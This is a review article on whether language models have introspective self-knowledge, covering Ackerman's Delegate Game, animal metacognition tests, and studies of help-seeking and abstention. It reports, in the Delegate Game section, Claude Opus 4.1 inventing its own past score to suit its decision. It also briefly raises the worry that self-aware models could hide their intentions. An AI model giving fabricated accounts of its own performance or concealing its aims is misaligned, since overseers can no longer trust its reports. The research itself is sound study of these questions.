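# Delegate games and self-prediction tests of introspection in language models

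## Why researchers test self-knowledge with choices and predictions

Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have any knowledge of themselves, and how an outsider could tell. A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, then adjust it, often using people's ratings, to make its replies useful and agreeable. The finished system will readily state its confidence as a percentage or explain how it did a sum, but such statements may not reflect what happens inside the program. Some researchers have therefore tried to test for self-knowledge without relying on them. In some experiments, a model must choose between answering a question and passing it to a teammate. In others, it must predict a feature of its own output, and the experimenters compare its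 prediction with an outsider's.

The terms metacognition and introspection come from psychology. Metacognition means monitoring one's own cognitive states and using that information to control behaviour. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Hampton gives the example of a student who skips the exam questions she is unsure of and returns to them after answering the ones she can do. Introspection is narrower and means getting knowledge of oneself from one's own internal states, though researchers differ on what it requires. Hampton defines it as the contemplation or perception of one's own mental states. The groups led by Binder and by Song, who work on language models, require the model to have information that a third party lacks.

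The public has taken an interest in this question before there is much evidence to answer it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) cites surveys suggesting that 20 to 30 percent of users already believe these systems are sentient. Ackerman also worries about safety, because a system with private information about itself would be harder to predict and might be better at hiding its intentions.

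### The trouble with asking

Ackerman argues against the obvious test of self-knowledge, which is to ask the model. The training text includes a great deal of writing about what it is like to doubt, remember or change one's mind, and a model retains much of it in compressed form. When someone asks the model about its own doubts, it can assemble a convincing reply by matching the question to such passages, without using any information about its internal state. Training also favours replies that people find plausible and pleasing, and a thoughtful account of one's inner life is usually both.

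Even an accurate self-report may be very weak evidence of introspection. If someone asks a model who was mayor of a small town in 1911 and it says it isn't sure, it will usually be right, since hardly anyone knows such things. But it could answer this way just because the question is obscure, without examining its own knowledge. Ackerman therefore excluded trials in which models declined a short-answer question and gave their own ignorance as the reason, rather than count them as introspection.

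Self-reports could still be true, but a model might produce the same words whether or not an internal state caused them, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the words alone.

### The opt-out test

Research on people relies heavily on verbal reports, as Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*. Animals can't give such reports, so comparative psychologists had to build their tests out of behaviour. Hampton lists four requirements for such a test: it must have a main task that the experimenter can score, performance on that task must vary, the animal must show a second behaviour from which the experimenter can infer monitoring, and the experimenter must check that this behaviour varies with performance.

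The usual second behaviour is declining. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, ran a version with six monkeys that shows the procedure clearly:

1. The monkey touches five pictures in sequence on a screen. Two of them come back, and its task is to pick the one that appeared earlier. Pictures that were close together in the list make a hard trial, and pictures far apart make an easy one.
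2. Before it can respond, the monkey must accept or decline the test. If it accepts, it gets two food pellets for a right answer, and nothing but a time-out for a wrong one. If it declines, it gets one pellet for certain.
3. On a third of the trials the option to decline is missing, and the monkey has to take the test.

A monkey that guesses between two pictures wins two pellets half the time, so it averages one pellet, the same as the sure reward for declining. The time-out makes declining slightly better. An animal that can tell when its memory is poor should therefore decline more often as the trials get harder. It should also be more accurate on tests it chose than on tests the experimenters forced on it, because the forced tests include those it would have declined. Templer and colleagues found both patterns.

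The founding experiment used a dolphin named Natua. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reviews the experiment, which Smith had published with other colleagues in 1995. Natua had to give a "high" response to a tone of 2,100 Hz, which he heard on half the trials, and a "low" response to any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response let him skip the trial and move on to an easy one. His threshold, the pitch at which he could no longer tell low from high, was about 2,080 Hz. He used the skip response most near 2,085 Hz, almost exactly where he was most likely to err. He also slowed down and waggled his head on some trials. Observers who did not know the pitches rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with his use of the skip response.

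Hampton thinks this striking result shows less than it seems to. Natua could have learned that tones in a certain narrow range brought poor rewards and avoided them, with no sense of his own uncertainty. To test this, Hampton proposed moving the whole task to a new range, such as 3,100 Hz against 2,200 to 3,099 Hz, and seeing whether Natua still skipped sensibly right away. Natua might also have used his own hesitation as the cue, or skipped because on hard trials he was not drawn strongly enough to either of the other responses. Smith and colleagues answer the first explanation by noting that skipping peaked about a ninth of a semitone below the high tone, which they argue is too close for any animal to have learned it as a separate kind of sound.

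Hampton's 2001 experiment ruled out most of these alternatives. A monkey studied a picture, waited, and then had to accept or decline a memory test before seeing the test, so it could not react to the difficulty of the choices. The pictures changed every day. On some trials there was no picture to study, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls this design the field's gold standard but denies that it settles the matter. A simple model reproduces the results without metacognition by giving declining a constant mild attraction and always letting the strongest response win. Smith and colleagues reply that such models would fit an obviously conscious person just as well. Researchers still dispute whether the animals need anything beyond first-order states, which are about the task rather than the animal's own mind.

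The most useful idea from this debate for language models is Hampton's distinction between private and public routes to the same behaviour. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you try to recall it, which nobody else can do for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you judge from your training and from what six-year-olds tend to ask, and the friend could judge about as well as you. Only the first case involves privileged access. A language model has privileged access when it can use information about itself that an observer with the same inputs cannot.

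A language model can draw on more public information than a monkey can when judging whether it will answer a question correctly. It can learn from its training text which topics people find hard. It can also use a question's topic, length and apparent difficulty, which anyone can see and which researchers call surface cues. But experimenters can do things with a model that they can't do with an animal, such as asking the same question again in a fresh session, where it has no memory of the first attempt. This lets them run a baseline test of what the model knows, in which it answers every question with no option to defer. With many models, they can also measure how strongly the model favoured each answer.

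### Measuring confidence and ruling out cues

A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that might come next. In a multiple-choice quiz, the tokens that matter are the answer letters. For example, a hypothetical model might assign probabilities of 0.97 to A and 0.01 to each of B, C and D on one question, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the same letters on another.

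Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, so higher entropy means the model is more uncertain. It is the negative sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm: H = −Σ p log₂ p. The entropy is 0.24 bits for the first question and 1.85 bits for the second. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, when all of them are equally likely.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal separates two kinds of case. Suppose the invented model gets three questions right, with top probabilities of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.55, and two wrong, with 0.70 and 0.40. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher probability in every pair except 0.55 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1. AUROC doesn't measure whether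 the probabilities match how often the model is right. Halving all five would make the model look very underconfident but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

Partial correlation deals with surface cues. Say that over a longer quiz the model tends to hand over the questions it got wrong at baseline, with a correlation of 0.40. Long questions could explain part of that. If length correlates 0.50 with being wrong and 0.60 with being handed over, what remains after removing length is

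(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.14.

Controlling for length removes about two thirds of the apparent self-knowledge. If the correlation between length and handing over had been 0.80, none would have been left. But the method removes only the cues that the researcher listed, so the effect of any other cue stays in the remainder and is counted as introspection.

Experimenters use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence, but Ackerman notes that the model has no direct access to them while it is deciding what to write, because its last step of computation produces them. At most, it might draw on some earlier internal signal that correlates with them. The experiments are meant to test whether the model has its own way of gauging its confidence.

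### Whether models know what they know

Research of this kind on language models goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The models were small by present standards, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most had no training as chat assistants. The team first tested calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent probability are right. The largest models were close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size.

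A well-calibrated answer is still a statement about the world. To study the model's own state of knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues added a small component to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They called its output P(IK), for "I know". When trained only on trivia, the component also helped predict which arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems the model would solve, though its percentages were often inaccurate on these new tasks. P(IK) rose when the researchers supplied a relevant document.

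The trained component shows that the model contains readable information about what it can answer. It doesn't show that the model uses this information on its own, and the opt-out test tests whether it does. The team also noted in a footnote that P(IK) might have learned how hard questions are in general rather than what this model knows. They checked this with two models of about equal ability that were trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. This modest effect is the earliest hint in this line of work of an advantage that other researchers later made the focus of their experiments.

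Those experiments separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a model can predict that it will be right. Ackerman tests this with his Delegate Game, in which a model can pass a question to a teammate. The second is whether a model can predict what it will say. It could predict that it will answer "Lyon" without being able to tell whether Lyon is correct. Researchers test this skill with self-prediction, in which the model forecasts a property of its output without producing the output first. The third is whether the model makes either prediction better than an outsider does. Researchers test this with cross-prediction, in which a second model makes the same forecast about the first. A model could do well on the first two questions without any privileged access to itself if the wording of each quiz item were enough to predict both its answer and whether that answer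 is correct.

Some researchers hold that a model's choices to answer or defer show that it uses an internal confidence signal. Others argue that if a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, it must have privileged access to itself. Sceptics hold that neither kind of result establishes introspection, because an outsider with the same information may do as well, and because an internal state can affect behaviour without the model knowing about it.

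## The Delegate Game: does a model hand over the questions it would get wrong?

In the Delegate Game, a language model and a teammate try to get as many hard questions right as possible. For each question, the model either answers or lets the teammate answer. Ackerman designed the game so that a model gains nothing by describing its confidence and has to act on it. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should hand those to the teammate and answer the rest.

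Ackerman published two interim reports on the forum LessWrong before the finished paper. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* gave results for nine models, and *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* gave results for 11. The finished paper, which he presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 17. Between versions he changed the question sets and how he measured success, and he added a control similar to one a reader of the first report had suggested.

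### How the game runs

Ackerman first gives each model a baseline test and records its answers and whether they were right. He also records the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters when the developer discloses them. For three Claude models without such data, he asks each multiple-choice question repeatedly and uses the share of times each letter comes up.

The game starts by showing the model 50 other questions from the same set, along with the answers it gave to them in the baseline test. The model doesn't see whether those answers were right, so it can't read off its own score. It does see whether the teammate got each question right, though not what the teammate answered, so it can work out how good the teammate is. Ackerman invents the teammate and its results, which lets him choose its accuracy. The model then gets a new question and replies either with an answer or with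 the letter T, which passes the question to the teammate.

A model trained on a lot of writing about exams may have learned how confident a person should be about a certain kind of question, and it may imitate that level of confidence. Ackerman hoped that a teammate with its own pattern of successes and failures would also make the model rely less on what it had learned.

He took 447 questions from GPQA, a published set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 500 from SimpleQA, a published set of short-answer factual questions, many of them obscure. In the first version of the game, models did much better on GPQA. GPQA tests reasoning and SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, but the two also differ in answer format, so he couldn't tell which difference mattered. He therefore made a short-answer version of GPQA, called GPSA, and a multiple-choice version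 of SimpleQA, called SimpleMC, for which Claude Opus 4 wrote the wrong options. When a short answer didn't match the reference answer exactly, three models from other developers judged it.

The questions were hard enough to make delegation worthwhile. Average accuracy ranged from 30 to 75 percent on multiple choice and from 9 to 42 percent on short answers. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The oldest were Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025.

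### What a good player gains

If the model has a chance p of getting a question right and its teammate has a chance t, answering adds p to the pair's expected score and delegating adds t. The model should therefore answer whenever p is greater than t. Suppose the model's chances on four questions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the teammate's chance is always 0.5.

| How the player chooses | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Expected score |
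|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Delegates everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Answers where its own chance beats the teammate's | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Answers what looks easy, when 1 and 2 look easy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Answers what looks easy, when 1 and 3 look easy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The best choice depends on the teammate as well as the question. If the teammate has a 0.8 chance of being right, the model should keep only the question it has a 0.9 chance of getting right. If the teammate's chance is 0.1, the model should keep all four. So a model can't play well just by handing over whatever seems hard.

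But a player can reach 2.6 without knowing anything about itself. If the first two questions look easy to everyone and the last two look hard, someone who has never seen the model answer a question could sort them correctly. A high team score is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge unless the experimenter has controlled for surface cues.

The two kinds of player score differently when how hard a question looks doesn't match the model's chance of answering it correctly. In the last row, the second question looks hard but the model knows the subject, while the third looks easy but the model is weak on it. A player going by appearances now scores 2.3, while a model that knows its own chances still scores 2.6. Only questions like these provide evidence of self-knowledge, and Ackerman's statistics are an attempt to isolate them.

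### Measuring the choices

*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* measured success by comparing a model's accuracy on the questions it kept with its baseline accuracy on all the questions in the game. Six of the nine models did significantly better on the GPQA questions they kept, typically by about 25 percentage points. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, eight of 11 models succeeded on GPQA but only two on SimpleQA.

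This measure depended on more than self-knowledge. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many. DeepSeek's model too often gave wrong answers during the game to questions it had answered correctly at baseline. Any of these faults could hide a real ability to tell which questions a model can answer. When Ackerman instead correlated each model's choice to answer with its baseline correctness, most models showed some ability on every question set, and the highest correlation was 0.32. He noted that surface cues could account for part of the correlation.

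In the finished paper, Ackerman controls for such cues with a partial correlation. For GPQA, the cues include the scientific field and human experts' difficulty ratings. For SimpleQA, they include the topic and the type of answer, such as a date or a person. He also controls for the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that disclose probabilities, he asks the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right and uses the reply as a further measure of public difficulty.

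If a model got 100 questions right and 100 wrong at baseline, then kept 65 of the ones it got right and 35 of the ones it got wrong, the plain correlation between correctness and choice would be 0.3. A model choosing at random would keep about equal shares of both.

Baseline correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, though. A model that guesses among four letters will be right about a quarter of the time. If it then hands over a question it had guessed correctly, because it doesn't know the answer, the measure counts a sensible choice as a mistake. The models' token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROC values between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model could follow its confidence perfectly and still keep many questions it had got wrong.

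For this reason Ackerman also correlates the model's choice to delegate or answer with the entropy of its baseline probabilities. This correlation reflects how closely the model followed its own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty was warranted. He could do this only with multiple-choice questions, because it isn't clear how to define entropy over short answers that a model can phrase in many ways.

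### What 17 models did

Many of the models were more likely to keep the questions they had got right than the surface cues could explain, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation with baseline correctness, across all models and question sets, was 0.3, and few models showed a significant effect on all four sets. Newer and more capable models did better, a trend that was statistically significant on three of the sets and just missed significance on SimpleMC.

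Whether a question called for facts or reasoning made no significant difference. This surprised Ackerman, because people seem to know at once whether they know a fact, but may have to work on a science problem before they can tell whether they can solve it. He didn't test people on the game, so the contrast with humans rests on his intuition.

The correlations with entropy were stronger. Most of the models whose probabilities are available showed a significant correlation on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was nearly 0.5. At that level, entropy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the model's choices that the surface cues don't explain. The correlations were weaker in thinking mode, where models write out reasoning before answering. By the time they choose a letter, they assign it nearly all the probability, so entropy hardly varies between questions.

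The entropy result is the better evidence of an internal signal, because a model's uncertainty in one prompt helped predict which questions it would hand over in a different prompt. But entropy can also reflect features of a question that anyone could see. Four very similar answer options will probably spread a model's probability across them, and they would make an outsider wary too. Ackerman's list of cues has no direct measure of this similarity, although the model's estimate of how well college-educated people would do may capture some of it.

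The team scores were poor. A model makes good use of its self-knowledge only if the pair does better than its stronger member alone. In the four-question example, the stronger member is the model, at 55 percent, and good choices raise the pair's score to 65 percent. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed this test, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases the pair scored well below its stronger member, so the model would have done better by always answering or always delegating.

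A poor team score doesn't show that a model lacks a confidence signal. The imaginary model keeps 65 of the questions it got right and 35 of those it got wrong. With a teammate who is right 50 percent of the time, the pair gets 115 of 200 right, or 57.5 percent, which is better than either would do alone. With a teammate who is right 70 percent of the time, the same choices give the pair 67.5 percent, when delegating everything would have given it 70. The model's self-knowledge is the same in both cases, but in the second it failed to raise its standard for answering.

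### Why the models played badly

Ackerman considers several possible reasons for the models' shortfall in performance, including a bias against delegating. Nearly all the models delegated more often when the teammate was better, so its record did affect their choices. Yet some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate that had answered all 50 questions correctly.

He measures this with a score that I'll write out because it shows what counts as bias here:

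bias = F × t − D × (1 − t)

F is the rate at which the model answered questions it had got wrong at baseline, D is the rate at which it handed the teammate questions it had got right, and t is the teammate's accuracy. If F is 30 percent and D is 10 percent, the bias is 0.22 when t is 0.8 and −0.02 when t is 0.2. The sign changes because F, which counts as overconfidence, gets more weight when the teammate is stronger, while D, which counts as underconfidence, gets less.

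An overconfident model could score high on this measure even if it had no reluctance to delegate. So Ackerman uses another measure for models whose probabilities are available. He takes the questions that the model answered although its top probability was below the teammate's accuracy, and adds up the differences. He does the same for the questions that it delegated although its top probability was above the teammate's accuracy. The score is the first total minus the second, divided by their sum. In the four-question example, if the model's probabilities match its true chances of being right, answering everything scores 1 and delegating everything scores −1.

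OpenAI's models leaned strongly towards answering rather than delegating. Ackerman tested four of them on two question sets in two formats each, and the bias was significant in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain why such a capable model did so badly. Grok 3 leaned the other way and delegated too much. Ackerman suspects that training on people's ratings gave the models something like a personality, which affected how they used their confidence. A strong bias also weakens the correlations, because a model that answers 95 questions out of 100 delegates only five, which gives little evidence of whether it can tell which ones it would get wrong.

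Another problem is that the models were inconsistent. On questions they chose to answer, nearly 30 percent of their answers differed from their baseline answers. The game gave them no reason to change, so Ackerman attributes the changes to the different text around the question. If a model's answer shifts with the prompt, its confidence may shift too, and the baseline would then not reflect how confident the model was when it chose whether to delegate. Leaving out the changed answers reduced the advantage of newer models but didn't remove it.

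The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30 percent of the surface cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy, so the models were delegating the kind of question they were good at. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. In *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although it did about as well on them as on others. Surface cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well as correctness or entropy did.

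Some models volunteered explanations when the prompt didn't forbid it, but these don't seem very reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 described the teammate's record fairly accurately but made up its own score, giving 11 out of 50 in one reply and 32 out of 50 in another, apparently to suit the decision it was about to make. Grok 3 passed questions to a teammate that had got 5 out of 50 right, while mentioning the answer it would have given. That answer often matched its baseline answer, especially where its baseline probability had been high, so Grok 3 was handing over some questions whose answers it was fairly sure of.

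### Rival explanations and their controls

A reader of *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* asked whether the models might just be recognizing hard questions and delegating them, with no clear model of themselves. Ackerman replied that he had included a teammate because of this worry, and that a model's past performance and entropy predicted what it would delegate better than human difficulty ratings did. This only partly answers the question, since human ratings are one measure of public difficulty and a language model might pick up others.

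In the same report, models did much better on SimpleQA when the game showed them which of their own 50 earlier answers had been right, and they often cited that record to explain their choices. Another model could use the same record, so Ackerman ran a tougher check on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown everything Sonnet had seen and asked whether this player would get each new question right. Gemini's forecasts helped predict what Sonnet delegated, but Sonnet's own baseline correctness added information beyond those forecasts and the other cues. For Grok 3, a similar effect on SimpleQA did not quite hold up under the controls.

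The Gemini check seems to me the most convincing control in this line of work, because the experimenter doesn't have to think of every cue in advance. An outside model gets the same inputs and uses whatever cues it finds. But Gemini may have missed cues that Sonnet noticed, and Ackerman reports the check only for this one case.

The early results held up better on GPQA. After controls, Grok 3's odds of delegating were 2.25 times as high for questions it had got wrong as for those it had got right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 5.12 times as high. The estimates were imprecise, and the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 14.8.

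If the teammate keeps models from relying on public difficulty, they should rely on it more in simpler tests. Ackerman tried two. In one, he asked each model how confident it was that it would get the question right, offering eight ranges from under 5 percent to over 90. These ratings followed surface cues more closely than the game choices did, and in most cases they followed entropy less closely. Asking directly for confidence is therefore a worse measure of the signal he was looking for, at least in these models.

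The other was the Pass Game, which has no teammate. The model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and can pass. Its expected gain from answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it should answer when p is above 0.5, the same rule as with a teammate who is right 50 percent of the time. The results looked broadly similar, though having a teammate seems to help a little. Choices in the Pass Game tracked the estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer more closely than choices in the Delegate Game did, with a statistically significant AUROC difference of 0.07. Entropy tracked choices slightly better in the Delegate Game, by 0.036, which fell just short of significance.

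*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that models that were too eager or too reluctant to answer in the Delegate Game behaved much the same way in a version without a teammate, where they could only answer or pass. They can't have been misjudging a teammate in that version, so the answering bias probably comes from the models' own habits.

Ackerman also reran the game for selected models with different random seeds, which changed both the 50 questions in the record and the questions in the game. More capable models again did clearly better than chance and weaker ones did little or no better, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection of questions.

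A more troubling explanation is that the model delegates whenever no letter beats a fixed preference for T. In the multiple-choice game, T competes with A, B, C and D to be the next token. Suppose T has the same strength on every question, say 0.45, and the strongest option always wins. The model would then answer when its best letter has a strength of 0.97 and delegate when its best letter has only 0.40. It would delegate exactly the questions it was unsure of, and its delegation would correlate strongly with entropy, although nothing in it monitors uncertainty. Crystal describes a model of this kind for the monkey experiments.

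The forum reader had worried about adding T to the usual four letters and suggested that the model decide first and answer afterwards. Ackerman replied that he had considered this but hadn't tried it, because he wanted the model to think about what it might answer rather than go by how hard the question looked. He built this version for the finished paper. The model sees the question and outputs only whether it will answer or delegate. If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and answers it.

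In this decision-only version, the correlations with entropy shrank, but the models generally still showed the effect. He ran it only on selected models that had already done well, and he concedes that the awkward format may have confused them. The control rules out competition between T and the answer letters at the output, so the effect should have vanished if that competition were the whole explanation. It can't rule out similar competition earlier in the computation, where the model may already be working out candidate answers before it decides.

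None of these controls addresses the possibility that a developer might have trained a model to expect trouble with certain kinds of question, such as exact dates. The model could then delegate those questions because of what it had learned about itself in training, without consulting its state at the time. Ackerman accepts that he can't fully exclude this. He thinks it unlikely to explain everything, since models from many developers succeed, and do so on obscure facts that nobody would have prepared them for. His reply is partly convincing, but a model with a general habit of delegating obscure questions wouldn't need to be prepared for each fact.

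### Delegation that follows difficulty

*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) describes a system that lacks all these controls, which helps show why they are needed. In it, three agents pass tasks to one another. All three are copies of GPT-4, but their instructions make one a specialist in reasoning, one in retrieving knowledge and one in writing code. Before starting a task, an agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The system combines this rating with the agent's past success rate on that kind of task, giving the rating a weight of 0.6 and the success rate 0.4. If the result is too low, the other agents assess themselves in the same way and the most confident one takes over.

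With 200 tasks at each level of difficulty, the agents delegated 10.5 percent of the easy tasks, 25.5 percent of the medium ones and 41.5 percent of the hard ones. Wang and Shu take this as a sign that the system recognises increasing difficulty, which may well be right. But difficulty here is a label on the task that outside observers could agree on. A program that delegated 21 easy tasks, 51 medium ones and 83 hard ones, chosen at random within each level, would produce the same percentages without using any information about an agent.

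The rise from 10.5 to 41.5 percent doesn't show whether an agent has self-knowledge. A better test would look within one difficulty level and check, for example, whether an agent handed over those of the 200 hard tasks that it would have failed. This requires a baseline test of every agent on every task, followed by controls for topic and wording.

The way the agents form their confidence adds to the problem, because two fifths of the combined score comes from a record of past results that is kept outside the model and that anyone could consult. The rating is closer to a self-assessment, but the prompt asks the agent to consider whether the task matches its expertise, and that expertise is defined in its written instructions. A retrieval agent that delegates a logic puzzle may just be relying on those instructions. The retrieval agent started 43.1 percent of all delegations, mostly by sending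 reasoning tasks to the reasoning agent.

The system got 82.4 percent of the tasks right, compared with 65.3 percent for a single GPT-4 and 73.7 percent for the best rival method of routing tasks. Removing the agents' stated confidence lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, so the ratings contained some useful information. But a team like this can benefit from public information about which agents are good at which tasks, without any privileged access.

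### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Delegate Game on models released in 2026. Ackerman has called for continued tracking of new models, but his next study, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), instead tests whether models can represent themselves and others as agents with knowledge and beliefs. The trend towards better self-knowledge in newer models therefore rests on models released by August 2025. Two other groups have since run related experiments that included some newer models.

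Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let reasoning models either answer a question or call a tool for help. They first ran each model without the tool to find out which questions it failed. Their main group was nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families, each tested on two sets of questions. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the model called the tool more often on questions it had failed than on those it had answered correctly. The median gap was 5.6 percentage points, which fits the weak tendency Ackerman described for models to hand over questions they would get wrong. But the gap isn't controlled for surface cues, and the researchers don't claim to have established introspection.

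They also found the same reluctance to delegate. When they offered a free expert described as always correct, models still answered between 19 and 96 percent of questions themselves, depending mostly on the question set, even though delegating every question would have maximized accuracy if the description was true. In their main experiment, they inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into the model's reasoning, which shifted its choices substantially. But a median of only 42 percent of the changes suited what the model could do unaided, about 2 points more than with random selection.

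The other study, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to Ackerman's payoff rule. It offered models help from an expert with a stated accuracy, but deducted points for using it. A right answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. A model should ask for help when its own chance of being right is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the deductions. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, with a prompt that didn't mention the expert. They used 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy and deductions.

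In all seven models studied closely, lower confidence went with more requests for help. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, the models asked for help on 38 to 98 percent of the questions they were least sure about, and on 0 to 52 percent of those they were most sure about. A confidence signal would produce this pattern, but the result isn't controlled in Ackerman's sense, because the analysis adjusts for the penalty and the expert's accuracy but not for features of the questions. The models also chose among four answers and the expert at a single output position, so the result is open to the worry about competing tokens that led Ackerman to his decision-only version.

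The models were bad at taking the expert's accuracy into account. Raising its stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a drop of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Ackerman's models had responded to the teammate's ability, perhaps because they saw 50 of its results rather than just a percentage.

When the penalty for asking was highest, asking always scored lower than answering. Even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own lost no points. The seven models still asked on 20.8 to 94.1 percent of questions. In a wider run with 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 clearly asked for help more than half the time at this penalty. For this wider run, You and colleagues report only how often each model asked, not how its requests related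 to its confidence, so the run can't show whether the newest systems are better at judging what they know.

Some of the failure is due to arithmetic. When the researchers gave models the accuracies and costs as numbers, with no quiz question attached, the models picked the better option only 58.5 to 69 percent of the time. They picked it 83.4 to 99.7 percent of the time when the two expected scores were already worked out. If the models in the Delegate Game had similar trouble, they could have had a usable sense of their own chances and still weighed them badly against the teammate's.

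One remedy is to take the decision away from the model. Wang (2026) concludes in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well models judge themselves, that outside support is a better route to safe autonomous systems than improved self-knowledge. A study by You and colleagues tested a similar approach with eight models on trivia questions. An external rule compared each model's stated confidence with the expert's accuracy and costs, then chose which answer to use. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy, ignoring the individual question, did as well or very slightly better, so the models' stated confidence on each question added nothing to the score.

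## Does confidence cause the choice to answer or abstain?

In the Delegate Game, models tended to delegate questions on which their baseline probabilities were spread out. This correlation doesn't establish that uncertainty caused the delegation, since some feature of a question could produce both. An experimenter can test this by changing the model's confidence while keeping the question the same. If confidence causes the choice, the choice should change as well.

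Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence causes this choice in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study done at Google DeepMind. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer, rather than delegation, where it passes the question to a teammate. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then let it abstain, then altered its internal activations, and finally told it how confident it had to be before answering. Their main models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025.

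### Confidence with no option to abstain

The team turned SimpleQA's factual questions into multiple choice. Each question has a right answer, a similar wrong answer, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one. For example, a question about who won an engineering award in 2010 offers three names and the unrelated answer "Golden Gate".

In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 of these questions, and the team recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. Raw probabilities are often far too extreme, so the team divided the model's underlying scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change the order of the options. If one of two options leads by 4 points, the raw probabilities are 98 and 2 percent. Dividing the scores by 4.1, the constant for GPT-4o, makes them 73 and 27 percent. The team chose each model's constant on a separate 1,000 questions so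 that confidence would match accuracy as closely as possible.

Measuring confidence at this stage keeps the decision to abstain from affecting the measurement. Once a prompt mentions abstaining, the model's probabilities may already reflect whether it is about to abstain. In the last phase, the team told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a certain level. This instruction altered the model's probabilities, so confidence measured under it predicted abstention almost by itself.

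### The threshold model

The second phase used the same questions but added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions and answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7 percent of all questions when it had to answer every one.

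Kumaran and colleagues describe the choice in two stages: the model forms some level of confidence, then compares it with a threshold. They don't assume a sharp cut-off, so they fit a logistic curve, in which the chance of abstaining falls smoothly as confidence rises. With confidence as the only predictor, the fitted curve for GPT-4o is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.746 − 4.871 × confidence)).

At a confidence of 0.4, the expression in brackets is 0.80 and the chance of abstaining is 69 percent. At 0.8, the expression is −1.15 and the chance is 24 percent. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which answering and abstaining are equally likely. The expression equals zero at that point, so the threshold is 2.746 / 4.871, or about 0.56.

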